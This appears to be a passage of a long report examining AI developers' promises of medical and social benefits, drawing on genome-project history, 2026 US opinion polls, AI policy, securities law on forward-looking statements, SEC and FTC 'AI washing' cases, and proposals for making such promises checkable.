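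DNA sequencing then improved faster than almost anyone had expected. The cost of sequencing one person's DNA fell more than 100,000-fold in twenty years, from about $95 million in 2001 to a little over $500. An improvement that doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, would have cut the cost about 1,000-fold over the same period. Yet in 2010 Francis Collins, who had led the Human Genome Project, conceded that its effects on clinical medicine had so far been modest.

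The main reason was biological. Scientists had hoped to find a few genes behind each common illness, but they found that hundreds or thousands of genetic differences contribute to conditions such as diabetes and heart disease, most by a tiny amount. These findings did not give drug companies an obvious target.

Progress was better on diseases caused by a single gene. After years of bold promises, gene therapy had suffered what Audétat calls a "cold shower" in 2000. In December 2023, more than seventy years after doctors learned the molecular cause of sickle cell disease, the FDA approved a treatment for it that edits patients' own cells. The treatment works very well, but it requires chemotherapy and a long hospital stay, and its list price was $2.2 million.

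A developer who expects AI to cure most diseases could fairly reply that the genome project supplied only data, while AGI would also supply the intelligence to interpret it. But in the genome case, the price of a crucial input fell 100,000-fold and most of the promised treatments still did not follow within twenty years, so falling prices for AI are weak evidence about when patients will benefit.

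### Late promises and failed ones

When one of these promises misses its date, it is hard to say whether it has failed or is merely late, because a supporter can describe any failure as a success that hasn't happened yet. A stricter rule is to call a promise late only once somebody has fulfilled it, and until then to say that it missed its date.

By this rule, the promised advances in chess, machine translation, speech recognition and computer proofs of important theorems came late, mostly by 30 to 50 years. Software that can answer questions like a specialist also came late. The prediction that most psychological theories would take the form of programs failed, as did Japan's plan to lead the world in a new kind of computer. The promise of new treatment for most diseases has not yet come true.

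Most of the late promises came true by a different method from the one that had attracted the money. Language models learned translation from huge amounts of text rather than from rules or formal logic, and most of the people who built them had not made the original promise. So the public eventually benefited, but the first investors usually got nothing. Even an investor who kept a full share of the payoff would have lost most of its value by waiting. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a payoff that arrives 30 years late is worth less than 6 percent of what it would have been worth on time.

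This history should make people cautious about predicted dates, but it is a poor guide to whether AGI is possible. Skeptics of computer chess and machine translation were often right for decades before they turned out to be wrong. The cases here are also the famous ones, and without a complete list of technological promises, nobody knows what share came true.

### Private money and paying customers

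Early AI programs depended on a few public agencies, which is why one critical report, Lighthill's, could do so much damage in Britain. Today a similar report would have to convince thousands of investors, as well as the customers who pay for AI. Customers who use a model to write software don't need to believe in AGI to renew their subscriptions, so their payments give developers some protection if that belief fades.

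Revenue does not guarantee that a market will last. The market for expert systems collapsed even though they had private investors, satisfied customers and measurable savings. Probably the most important difference today is that an AI developer can sell the same model to a programmer, a lawyer and a student, while a company that sold expert systems had to start almost from the beginning with each new job. Customers can also see AI models improve from one year to the next, which expert systems rarely did.

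Private funding makes a loss of faith in AI more dangerous than it was in earlier cycles. When a research council lost faith, it could cancel a few grants without most people noticing. If investors lose faith now, the losses will reach shareholders and lenders across the economy. Lindsay thinks a financial crisis caused by a sudden retreat from AI could be a bigger problem for global security than an explosion of machine intelligence. After such a crash, the models would still work and companies could keep selling them, but data center chips become outdated within a few years, and someone would have to pay to replace them.

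## How do the promises affect public opinion and policy?

AI developers also depend on people who do not invest in them. Towns can block data centers, legislators decide what companies may do, and patients and parents choose whether to use the products. Developers have promised these people cures for diseases and AI tutors for years, but Americans have recently become warier of AI.

### What the public expects

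In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, asked 5,119 American adults what impact AI would have over the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than twice as many expected a negative effect on society as a positive one. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in education and in day-to-day life. Gallup asked a similar question about AI in general in a survey with Bentley University (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026).

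| Survey of US adults | Subject | Positive | Negative | Mixed or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Society, next 20 years | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | You personally, next 20 years | 23% | 31% | 46% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Day-to-day life | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Education | 27% | 64% | 9% |
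| Gallup, 2026 | AI in general | 9% | 39% | 52% |

Quinnipiac's results look more polarized partly because its question had no middle option, whereas Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Changes over time within each poll are more informative. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64 percent in a year. In Gallup's, the share saying AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent, about the same level as in 2023.

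People are most hopeful about medicine, although the best figures are from 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts, whom Pew surveyed that year. Forty-four percent of the public and 84 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care over 20 years. The figures were 24 and 61 percent for school education, and 20 and 36 percent for the environment. The experts had written or presented work at AI conferences. They know the technology better than most people, but many earn a living from it, and they are not necessarily experts on hospitals or schools.

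Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in many other countries. Stanford HAI reports a 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in which 59 percent said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, though 52 percent said the products made them nervous.

Few Americans trust companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In Pew Research Center (2026), 8 percent had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in US companies to do so, while 59 percent had little or none. The share with confidence was also 8 percent in the August 2024 survey, in which 44 percent expected AI to improve medical care, so at least 36 percent of adults expected the medical benefit without having much confidence in the companies. Bentley University found that 79 percent of adults under 30 did not trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

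### Do the promises change minds?

Public opinion worsened while developers were making more promises, but fear for jobs also grew, so the decline doesn't show that the promises backfired. In Gallup's survey, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 73 to 79 percent in a year. To isolate the effect of a promise, researchers have to show it to a randomly chosen group of people and not to others.

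*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) tested real statements by developers and investors, but measured only whether people agreed with them. Almost 6,200 Americans read the quotations without the speakers' names. Of these respondents, 38 percent agreed with Altman's statement that AI would speed up scientific progress and greatly improve life, and 18 percent disagreed. Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a "moral obligation" split people almost evenly, 32 to 31 percent. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment. Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws, though they kept the wording neutral enough that some respondents accused them of favoring AI.

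Experiments have tested whether messages resembling developers' promises change people's opinions. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) showed some people one sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Afterwards, 59 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of people who had read nothing. In May 2024, researchers tested a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health, jobs, safety and education. It raised people's ratings of AI's future impact by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, while a matching article about the risks lowered them by 0.8 points.

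Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, also showed one group headlines about AI's benefits, but their article focuses on the effects of warnings. None of these experiments tested whether a promise from a named developer changed people's views weeks later. A detailed, one-sided article can clearly shift opinion a little for a few minutes, but nobody has shown that developers' promises do so in ordinary life.

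Local benefits may be more persuasive than distant ones. The Rainey Center, a think tank, read voters various statements in favor of data centers. After hearing about upgrades to the electricity grid, 42 percent said they had become more supportive. This is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what changes their minds, and support in a survey may not carry over to a planning meeting. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61 percent of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July opposed having a data center nearby, 12 points more than four months earlier. Their views of AI's effect on the country had hardly changed.

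### Amodei's post and the replies

On August 15, 2026, Amodei published a long post on X in response to the investor Gavin Baker. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), Baker had blamed Amodei on a podcast for turning the public against AI and so adding to the opposition to data centers. Baker wanted him to present AI more positively.

Amodei agreed that the public's negative view was a big problem, but he blamed a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the tech industry. Willison (2026) reproduces the central passage, in which Amodei wrote that the claim that AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people thought it deceptive. He argued that a marketing campaign would not help and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He wrote that "by far the most accurate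 criticism" of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) adds that he saw "early glimmers" of great results in biology and vowed to avoid empty promises in the meantime.

The admission was unusually frank for someone preparing to sell shares, and the record on drugs supports it. His claim that most people find the cancer promise deceptive is harder to confirm, because none of these surveys covered it. The closest evidence is that more people accepted than rejected Altman's statement about science when they didn't know who had said it, so people may object more to the company making the promise than to the promise itself.

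An OpenAI employee made a similar point in reply, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026). She observed that drug companies constantly deliver medical advances but are still among the least trusted businesses. She expected people to judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying, secrecy and who ends up with the power. This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, and a cure that few patients could afford might even increase distrust.

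Other replies were about whether the cure would come. Elon Musk wrote "AI will do it", according to Webull's *Elon Musk Says 'AI Will Do It'*. Fidji Simo, the former OpenAI executive, said she disagreed with Amodei on most things but found this point "spot on", Benzinga reports. She complained that people assume better models will lead directly to cures and forget the biological data needed. Her reply is more useful than Musk's because people could start collecting that data now.

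Jory Bell leads investments in AI-driven biology at the venture firm Playground Global. He told Transformer that companies which raise millions or billions by promising to cure all disease could set off "negative cycles of disillusionment" and risk "poisoning the well" for others if the cures don't arrive. His fear is reasonable, because gene therapy and AI have both been through such slumps. Some of the harm would fall on researchers who had promised something much smaller, such as a better way to choose molecules.

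On November 10, less than three months after Amodei's cautious post, Anthropic released a video for investors in which he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) likened the claim to those of Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for defrauding investors in her blood-testing company. The comparison is unfair, since Holmes misled people about what her machines could already do and Amodei was making a prediction. But his prediction is much firmer than the "potentially curing" in Anthropic's prospectus, he made it while selling shares, and by his own account in August, most people would find it deceptive.

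### How promised benefits enter policy

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is the clearest official statement of the promises. Its introduction predicts that AI will help Americans discover materials, manufacture new drugs, harness energy in new ways and create radically new forms of education. The plan calls for faster permits for data centers and power plants, and for fewer rules, on the grounds that AI is "too important to smother in bureaucracy". It presents the benefits as a reason for policy, alongside the aim of beating other countries.

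An executive order issued the same day put the part about permits into practice. It told federal agencies to speed up approval of large data centers, generally those needing more than 100 megawatts of new power, and of the power lines and plants that serve them. The order justifies this on grounds of national security, prosperity and scientific leadership. It doesn't mention cures or tutors, and a reader could accept its reasoning without believing in AGI.

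The promise of faster discovery is much more central to the Genesis Mission, a research program that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the program's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform on which AI can test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 challenges in fields such as biotechnology, critical materials and nuclear fusion, and it must report scientific results every year. These requirements turn a broad promise into tasks that officials can check, something developers have rarely done.

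Opponents of regulation rely more on arguments about rivalry. In December 2025, Trump signed an order to limit state AI laws, a day after telling technology executives that his administration was "committed to total dominance in technology", according to Fortune (2025). After Amodei's post, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that a federal regulator would cause long waits for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China. Kahn replied that restaurants and carmakers compete vigorously under safety rules. Developers appeal more to medical benefits when they lobby for themselves, as when Amodei and Zuckerberg cite future cures in asking for faster drug approval.

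*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) argues that politicians facing hard problems are tempted to accept the solution that AGI companies offer. The Action Plan's introduction fits this argument. But the documents can't show that officials would have acted differently without the promises, because competition with China alone would have been reason enough for most of these policies.

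Voters may not reward politicians for supporting AI infrastructure. Toscano and Stone surveyed voters about an imaginary candidate whose position they randomly varied. Republican-leaning voters nationally were fairly neutral about faster permits for power plants serving AI data centers, while those in the six states the survey examined closely were more negative.

### Known remedies and the cost of delay

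Salvaggio mainly objects that the pursuit of AGI encourages people to postpone decisions they could make today, in the hope that a future system will make them easier. Schmidt's bet on AI and the climate is an example. Writing in March 2025, Salvaggio could cite a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. The results of 2026 have weakened that part of his case. His objection to postponement still applies, because a known remedy can save lives whether or not AGI is near.

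GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best malaria programs save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, $1 billion would save about 200,000 people, though such programs could not absorb unlimited money. By comparison, Transformer puts investment in AI for the life sciences at more than $70 billion between 2020 and 2024. But most of this was private money invested for profit, and investors who gave up on AI would probably have bought other shares rather than donated to malaria programs.

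The critics' argument is therefore stronger for public money and officials' time. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of US medical research, by about 40 percent, and launched the Genesis Mission the same year. This looks like diversion, though the administration gave other reasons for the cut and Congress rejected the cut.

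Defenders of rapid development reply that caution also does harm. In a 2023 manifesto, Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The argument is personal for Amodei, who has said that his father died of an illness that became largely curable only a few years later. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reports that Amodei became emotional about his father's death while answering critics.

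Transformer notes that more than 188,000 people die of cancer every week, or about 9.8 million a year. The expected cost of a delay is

lives lost ≈ 9.8 million × *d* × *p* × *s*

where *d* is the delay to the cure in years, *p* is the probability that AI will produce one, and *s* is the share of deaths it would prevent. A six-month delay, with a 10 percent chance of preventing half of all cancer deaths, would cost about 245,000 lives. That is an enormous number even on cautious assumptions, so defenders are right that delay needs a justification. The formula is easy to misuse, however, because *d* is the delay to patients, not to a model's release. If researchers are still collecting the data that the model needs, a later release may not delay the cure at all.

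The calculation also has to include the risk of moving too fast. Suppose that AI would certainly end all cancer deaths, and that waiting a year would mean 9.8 million more deaths. Waiting would still reduce the expected number of deaths if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone, about 8.3 billion people, by more than 0.12 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death from any cause, roughly 60 million a year, the threshold would be about 0.7 points. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, and waiting helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. But anyone who takes the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus seriously can't decide whether to wait by counting cancer deaths alone.

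Some people who might benefit from a cure would choose to wait. Emma Pierson, an AI researcher at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. She wrote that she would "wait a little longer for a cure" if that let people approach AI more carefully. Neither Pierson nor the executives who cite dying patients as a reason to hurry can speak for those patients.

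The case against delay is much stronger for products that already work. AI Consult helps clinicians in Kenya make fewer errors, so people could use the study's results to estimate the harm from a rule that kept it out of clinics for a year. Regulators could also restrict either AI Consult or AGI research without restricting the other.

Defenders add that large projects need an inspiring goal to attract talent and keep people working together. Salvaggio answers that the world has plenty of ambitious problems without AGI. Inspiring goals have helped large projects in the past, but the ones that worked best were specific. President Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man on the moon and bring him back safely before the decade was out, and the Human Genome Project set out to sequence the human genome. Engineers could work backwards from those goals to a list of tasks. Scientists couldn't do the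 same for "curing cancer" until they had chosen which cancer to cure.

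## Can anyone be held to these promises?

In November 2026, Amodei told investors that cancer would be a relic of the past in less than a decade. If cancer is still common in 2036, people who bought Anthropic's shares because of that statement will probably have no legal claim. US law can punish companies for misdescribing what exists or what they believe, but it is lenient about predictions that turn out to be wrong.

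### What counts as misleading investors

Investors who sue over a company's statements usually have to show a material misstatement. This is a false statement of fact, or an omission that makes a statement misleading, about something a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Under the main antifraud rule, section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, they must also show that the speaker knew the truth or recklessly ignored it. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue over a false statement in the documents a company files to sell shares, and they don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

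In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event to investors depends on both its probability and its size. By that test, a cure for cancer could matter to them even if it were unlikely. But courts dismiss claims over puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The Supreme Court also held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in an offering document isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis.

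In 1995, Congress created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, which are a company's statements about its future plans or results, such as revenue projections. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company is not liable in a private lawsuit if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, it is liable only if the investor proves that the executive who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false.

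The safe harbor covers only companies that already file regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so private companies can't use it. It also excludes statements connected with an initial public offering (IPO), and it doesn't stop the SEC from bringing its own case.

Warnings can still help where the safe harbor doesn't apply. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which courts developed, good warnings can make it unreasonable to rely on the optimistic statement they accompany. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable, says public and private companies can both use this defense. The defense is one reason for a long list of risks like the one in Anthropic's prospectus. Specific warnings are safer than general ones. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes a decision, *Asher*, in which the court let investors seek evidence about whether a company's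 warnings were adequate, unless the warnings had identified the risk that came about.

### Three sentences

"AI could cure cancer" is almost impossible to challenge in court. It names no company or date, and "could" commits the speaker to very little, so a judge would probably treat it as puffery or opinion. It also may not count as a forward-looking statement, since it concerns a technology and not the speaker's own plans. Amodei's "less than a decade" is firmer, and the safe harbor for forward-looking statements probably doesn't cover it, because he said it in a video for investors just before an IPO. But because he also said "I think", an investor would probably have to show that he didn't believe it or that he left out important facts about his reasons.

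The claim "Our model discovered this molecule" describes something that has already happened, so warnings about the future can't protect a company from liability for it. Laboratory records could show that the claim was false, for example if scientists had chosen the molecule themselves. *Consequences Clear for Firms that are AI Washing*, by Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, describes a similar case against the health company Sema4. The court let investors sue over Sema4's claim to have a "proprietary health intelligence platform" that used "state-of-the-art AI". In the molecule claim, the word "discovered" is hard to judge because people haven't agreed how much AI must contribute to a discovery. A company could avoid the problem by listing the steps its model performed.

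A dated revenue target, such as "$200 billion in 2029", is the easiest of these statements to check, but it is also the kind of statement Congress wrote the safe harbor to protect. A listed company that gave meaningful warnings with its target would not be liable to its shareholders for missing it. A company making the same projection in its IPO would have to rely on the bespeaks-caution doctrine instead. In either case, the SEC could act if the figure had no reasonable basis.

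Companies therefore have a legal reason to keep their grandest promises vague. Adding a date and a measurable target makes a promise more useful to the public, but it also gives a plaintiff something to prove false.

### What regulators have punished

In March 2024, the SEC (2024) announced its first cases over "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about a company's AI. The investment adviser Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big". Another adviser, Global Predictions, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found both claims false. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) describes a later case, in which the advertising company Kubient had told IPO investors that its AI prevented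 about 300 percent more ad fraud than competing products, although it had analyzed no actual data. Kubient's former chief executive was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

Some companies allegedly passed off human work as AI. The SEC (2025) charged Presto Automation over a product that takes drive-through orders. Cooley PubCo (2025) explains that Presto at first used another company's AI without disclosing it, then claimed that its own version eliminated human order taking, though people were still heavily involved. The SEC did not fine Presto because it was in financial trouble and had taken steps to correct the problem.

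Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, faces more serious charges. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that he raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers entered many of the orders by hand. The government says the true automation rate was "effectively zero". Saniger has pleaded not guilty to parallel criminal charges. In June 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel called this the first AI-disclosure case to head toward trial instead of settling, so courts have barely tested how far liability for AI washing extends.

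The newest of these cases, the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), is also the closest to a promise about the future. It describes a start-up that raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors for a marketplace for AI products. The company projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024. The SEC alleged that the projections "lacked any reasonable basis", but it relied on facts about the company at the time. The marketplace was in testing until 2022, and the waitlist of customers did not exist. The founder agreed to pay about $109,000 in penalties, repayment and interest, about 2 percent of what the company had raised.

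Private lawsuits follow much the same pattern. CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) counted 87 securities class actions over AI-related statements between 2021 and March 2026. Investors challenged claims about demand for AI products or the company's ability to make money from them in 67 of the suits and alleged AI washing in 37, with many suits including both. None of CRA's eight categories covers a failure to deliver a public benefit such as a cure, which makes sense because shareholders sue over their own losses. Future investors may also find it harder to get to court, because the SEC now allows companies going public to require arbitration of fraud claims, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Hands Victory to IPO Issuers Who Want to Avoid Class-Action Lawsuits* (2025).

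The SEC is also bringing fewer enforcement actions overall. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 583 in fiscal 2024 and 348 in fiscal 2026, though the agency's leaders say they don't measure success by case counts. The enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October that the SEC was examining AI companies' disclosures. He wants investors to "know what they're getting into" (Prentice, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, 2026). His concern is more with business risks than with promised cures. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) adds that in 2024 SEC staff said they would consider whether claims about AI's prospects had a reasonable basis, but their statement was not a binding rule.

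The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers, whether or not those consumers own shares. In 2024 it charged DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that it also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. The reported topics concern how the companies treat customers now and don't include promises about future cures or tutors.

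### Europe's rule for green promises

European consumer law is stricter about environmental promises. Since September 27, 2026, national laws under EU Directive 2024/825 have required companies that advertise their future environmental performance to publish a realistic plan with measurable, dated targets. An independent expert must regularly check their progress and make the findings available to consumers. American courts often accept vagueness as a defense, but the directive bans general praise such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can demonstrate recognized excellent environmental performance.

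The directive applies to commercial messages aimed at consumers about a product's or company's own effect on the environment. It would probably not cover Altman's essay on "fixing the climate" or a policy paper about AI's potential to cut global emissions. Many of the poorly sourced claims in Joshi's review appeared in reports and articles, which the directive may not cover either. Still, its requirements for claims about the future are a good model for promises about health and education.

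### Checks outside the courts

Companies and funders have other ways to make a promise binding, or at least checkable.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Against what measure | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors, and shareholders with enough stock to sue | Whether directors balanced profit with other interests | A possible lawsuit that is hard to win |
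| OpenAI Foundation's health pledge | Its board and state attorneys general | Proper use of charitable money | No stated penalty if diseases persist |
| Scored forecast | Anyone with the outcome data | What actually happened | A worse public record |
| Milestone funding | The funder | Results named in a contract | No further payment |

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run. That purpose doesn't specify a disease, date or measure. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed company can sue over the balancing duty if together they own at least 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares, so a pension fund could easily qualify. People who don't own shares, such as patients waiting for a cure,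 can't sue over the duty. Directors meet it if they are informed and disinterested and at least some sensible people would approve their decision. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but its board chooses the standards, and Delaware doesn't require an outside audit.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI's risks. It mentioned health datasets and funding for scientists, but gave no schedule and did not divide the money between the two areas. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can intervene if the foundation misuses charitable assets, but not because a disease remains uncured. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so its ability to pay depends on the company's value.

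The Brier score measures a forecast's error as (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Shane Legg's forecast of a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028 will score 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by then, so a single 50 percent forecast can't be used to judge a forecaster's skill. A developer would need to publish many forecasts, including some about outcomes for patients, before outsiders could judge its record.

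Milestone funding has the strongest consequences, and drug companies already use it with AI developers. In January 2024 Isomorphic Labs announced partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis that paid it $82.5 million upfront, less than 3 percent of the possible total. It would receive the rest, up to about $2.9 billion, only if the work reached agreed milestones. Investors in AGI would find this harder to copy, because developers have to pay for a data center before they can train a model in it. But a government could tie tax breaks or later grants to results.

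### Rewriting a promise about disease

Suppose a developer promises that AI will make cancer a relic of the past within a decade. A checkable version might be:

> In 2035, the age-adjusted US death rate from cancer will be no higher than 71 per 100,000 people, half the 2023 rate of 141.8. The rate published by the National Center for Health Statistics will determine whether we have kept this promise. If the rate is higher, we will give $1 billion to an independent cancer research fund.

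Cancer is more common in older people, so without age adjustment the death rate can rise simply because the population ages. If the age-adjusted rate kept falling by 2 percent a year, it would reach about 111 by 2035 without extra help from AI. A developer that promised only to cut cancer deaths by a fifth would therefore get credit for progress that was likely anyway. Halving the rate would be a huge achievement, but cancer would still be far from a relic. A 95 percent cut would bring the rate to about 7.

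No developer controls the national death rate. It could fall because fewer people smoke, or stay high because patients can't afford a good new drug. The developer should therefore also commit to a result closer to its own work, such as that by the end of 2031 a drug its model designed will have lengthened patients' lives in a phase 3 trial and won FDA approval. A developer that met this commitment but missed the national target could fairly say it had kept part of its promise.

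### Would accountability discourage honest ambition?

Developers could reasonably object that a penalty for failure would silence honest people along with dishonest ones. Suppose a promise brings in funding worth *G*, and missing it incurs a penalty *L*. An honest speaker who sees a 20 percent chance of success expects to pay 0.8*L*, so making the promise is worthwhile only if *L* is less than 1.25*G*. Someone who knows the promise is empty expects to pay all of *L*, so will make it only if *L* is less than *G*. A penalty between *G* and 1.25*G* would deter only the dishonest speaker, but regulators could hardly set it that precisely. A larger penalty would also deter the honest speaker, and the public might never hear about a project worth trying.

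IPO law may already have this effect. The law professor Amanda Rose argues that excluding IPOs from the safe harbor silences nearly all public projections by management, which hurts reasonable investors. The SEC can create further exemptions, and Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Announces IPO Modernization Initiative* (2026) reports that the SEC's chair has asked staff for ways to improve the IPO process. More protection for projections would help investors if companies used it to publish figures and the assumptions behind them, rather than to repeat that AI could cure cancer.

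The objection is much weaker if developers are held accountable for the odds they state. A developer that sees a 20 percent chance of halving cancer deaths by 2035 has an expected Brier score (lower is better) of 0.16 if it publishes that figure, but 0.52 if it claims 80 percent. Scoring therefore penalizes exaggeration without penalizing long shots, though developers would have to replace words such as "could" and "maybe" with numbers.
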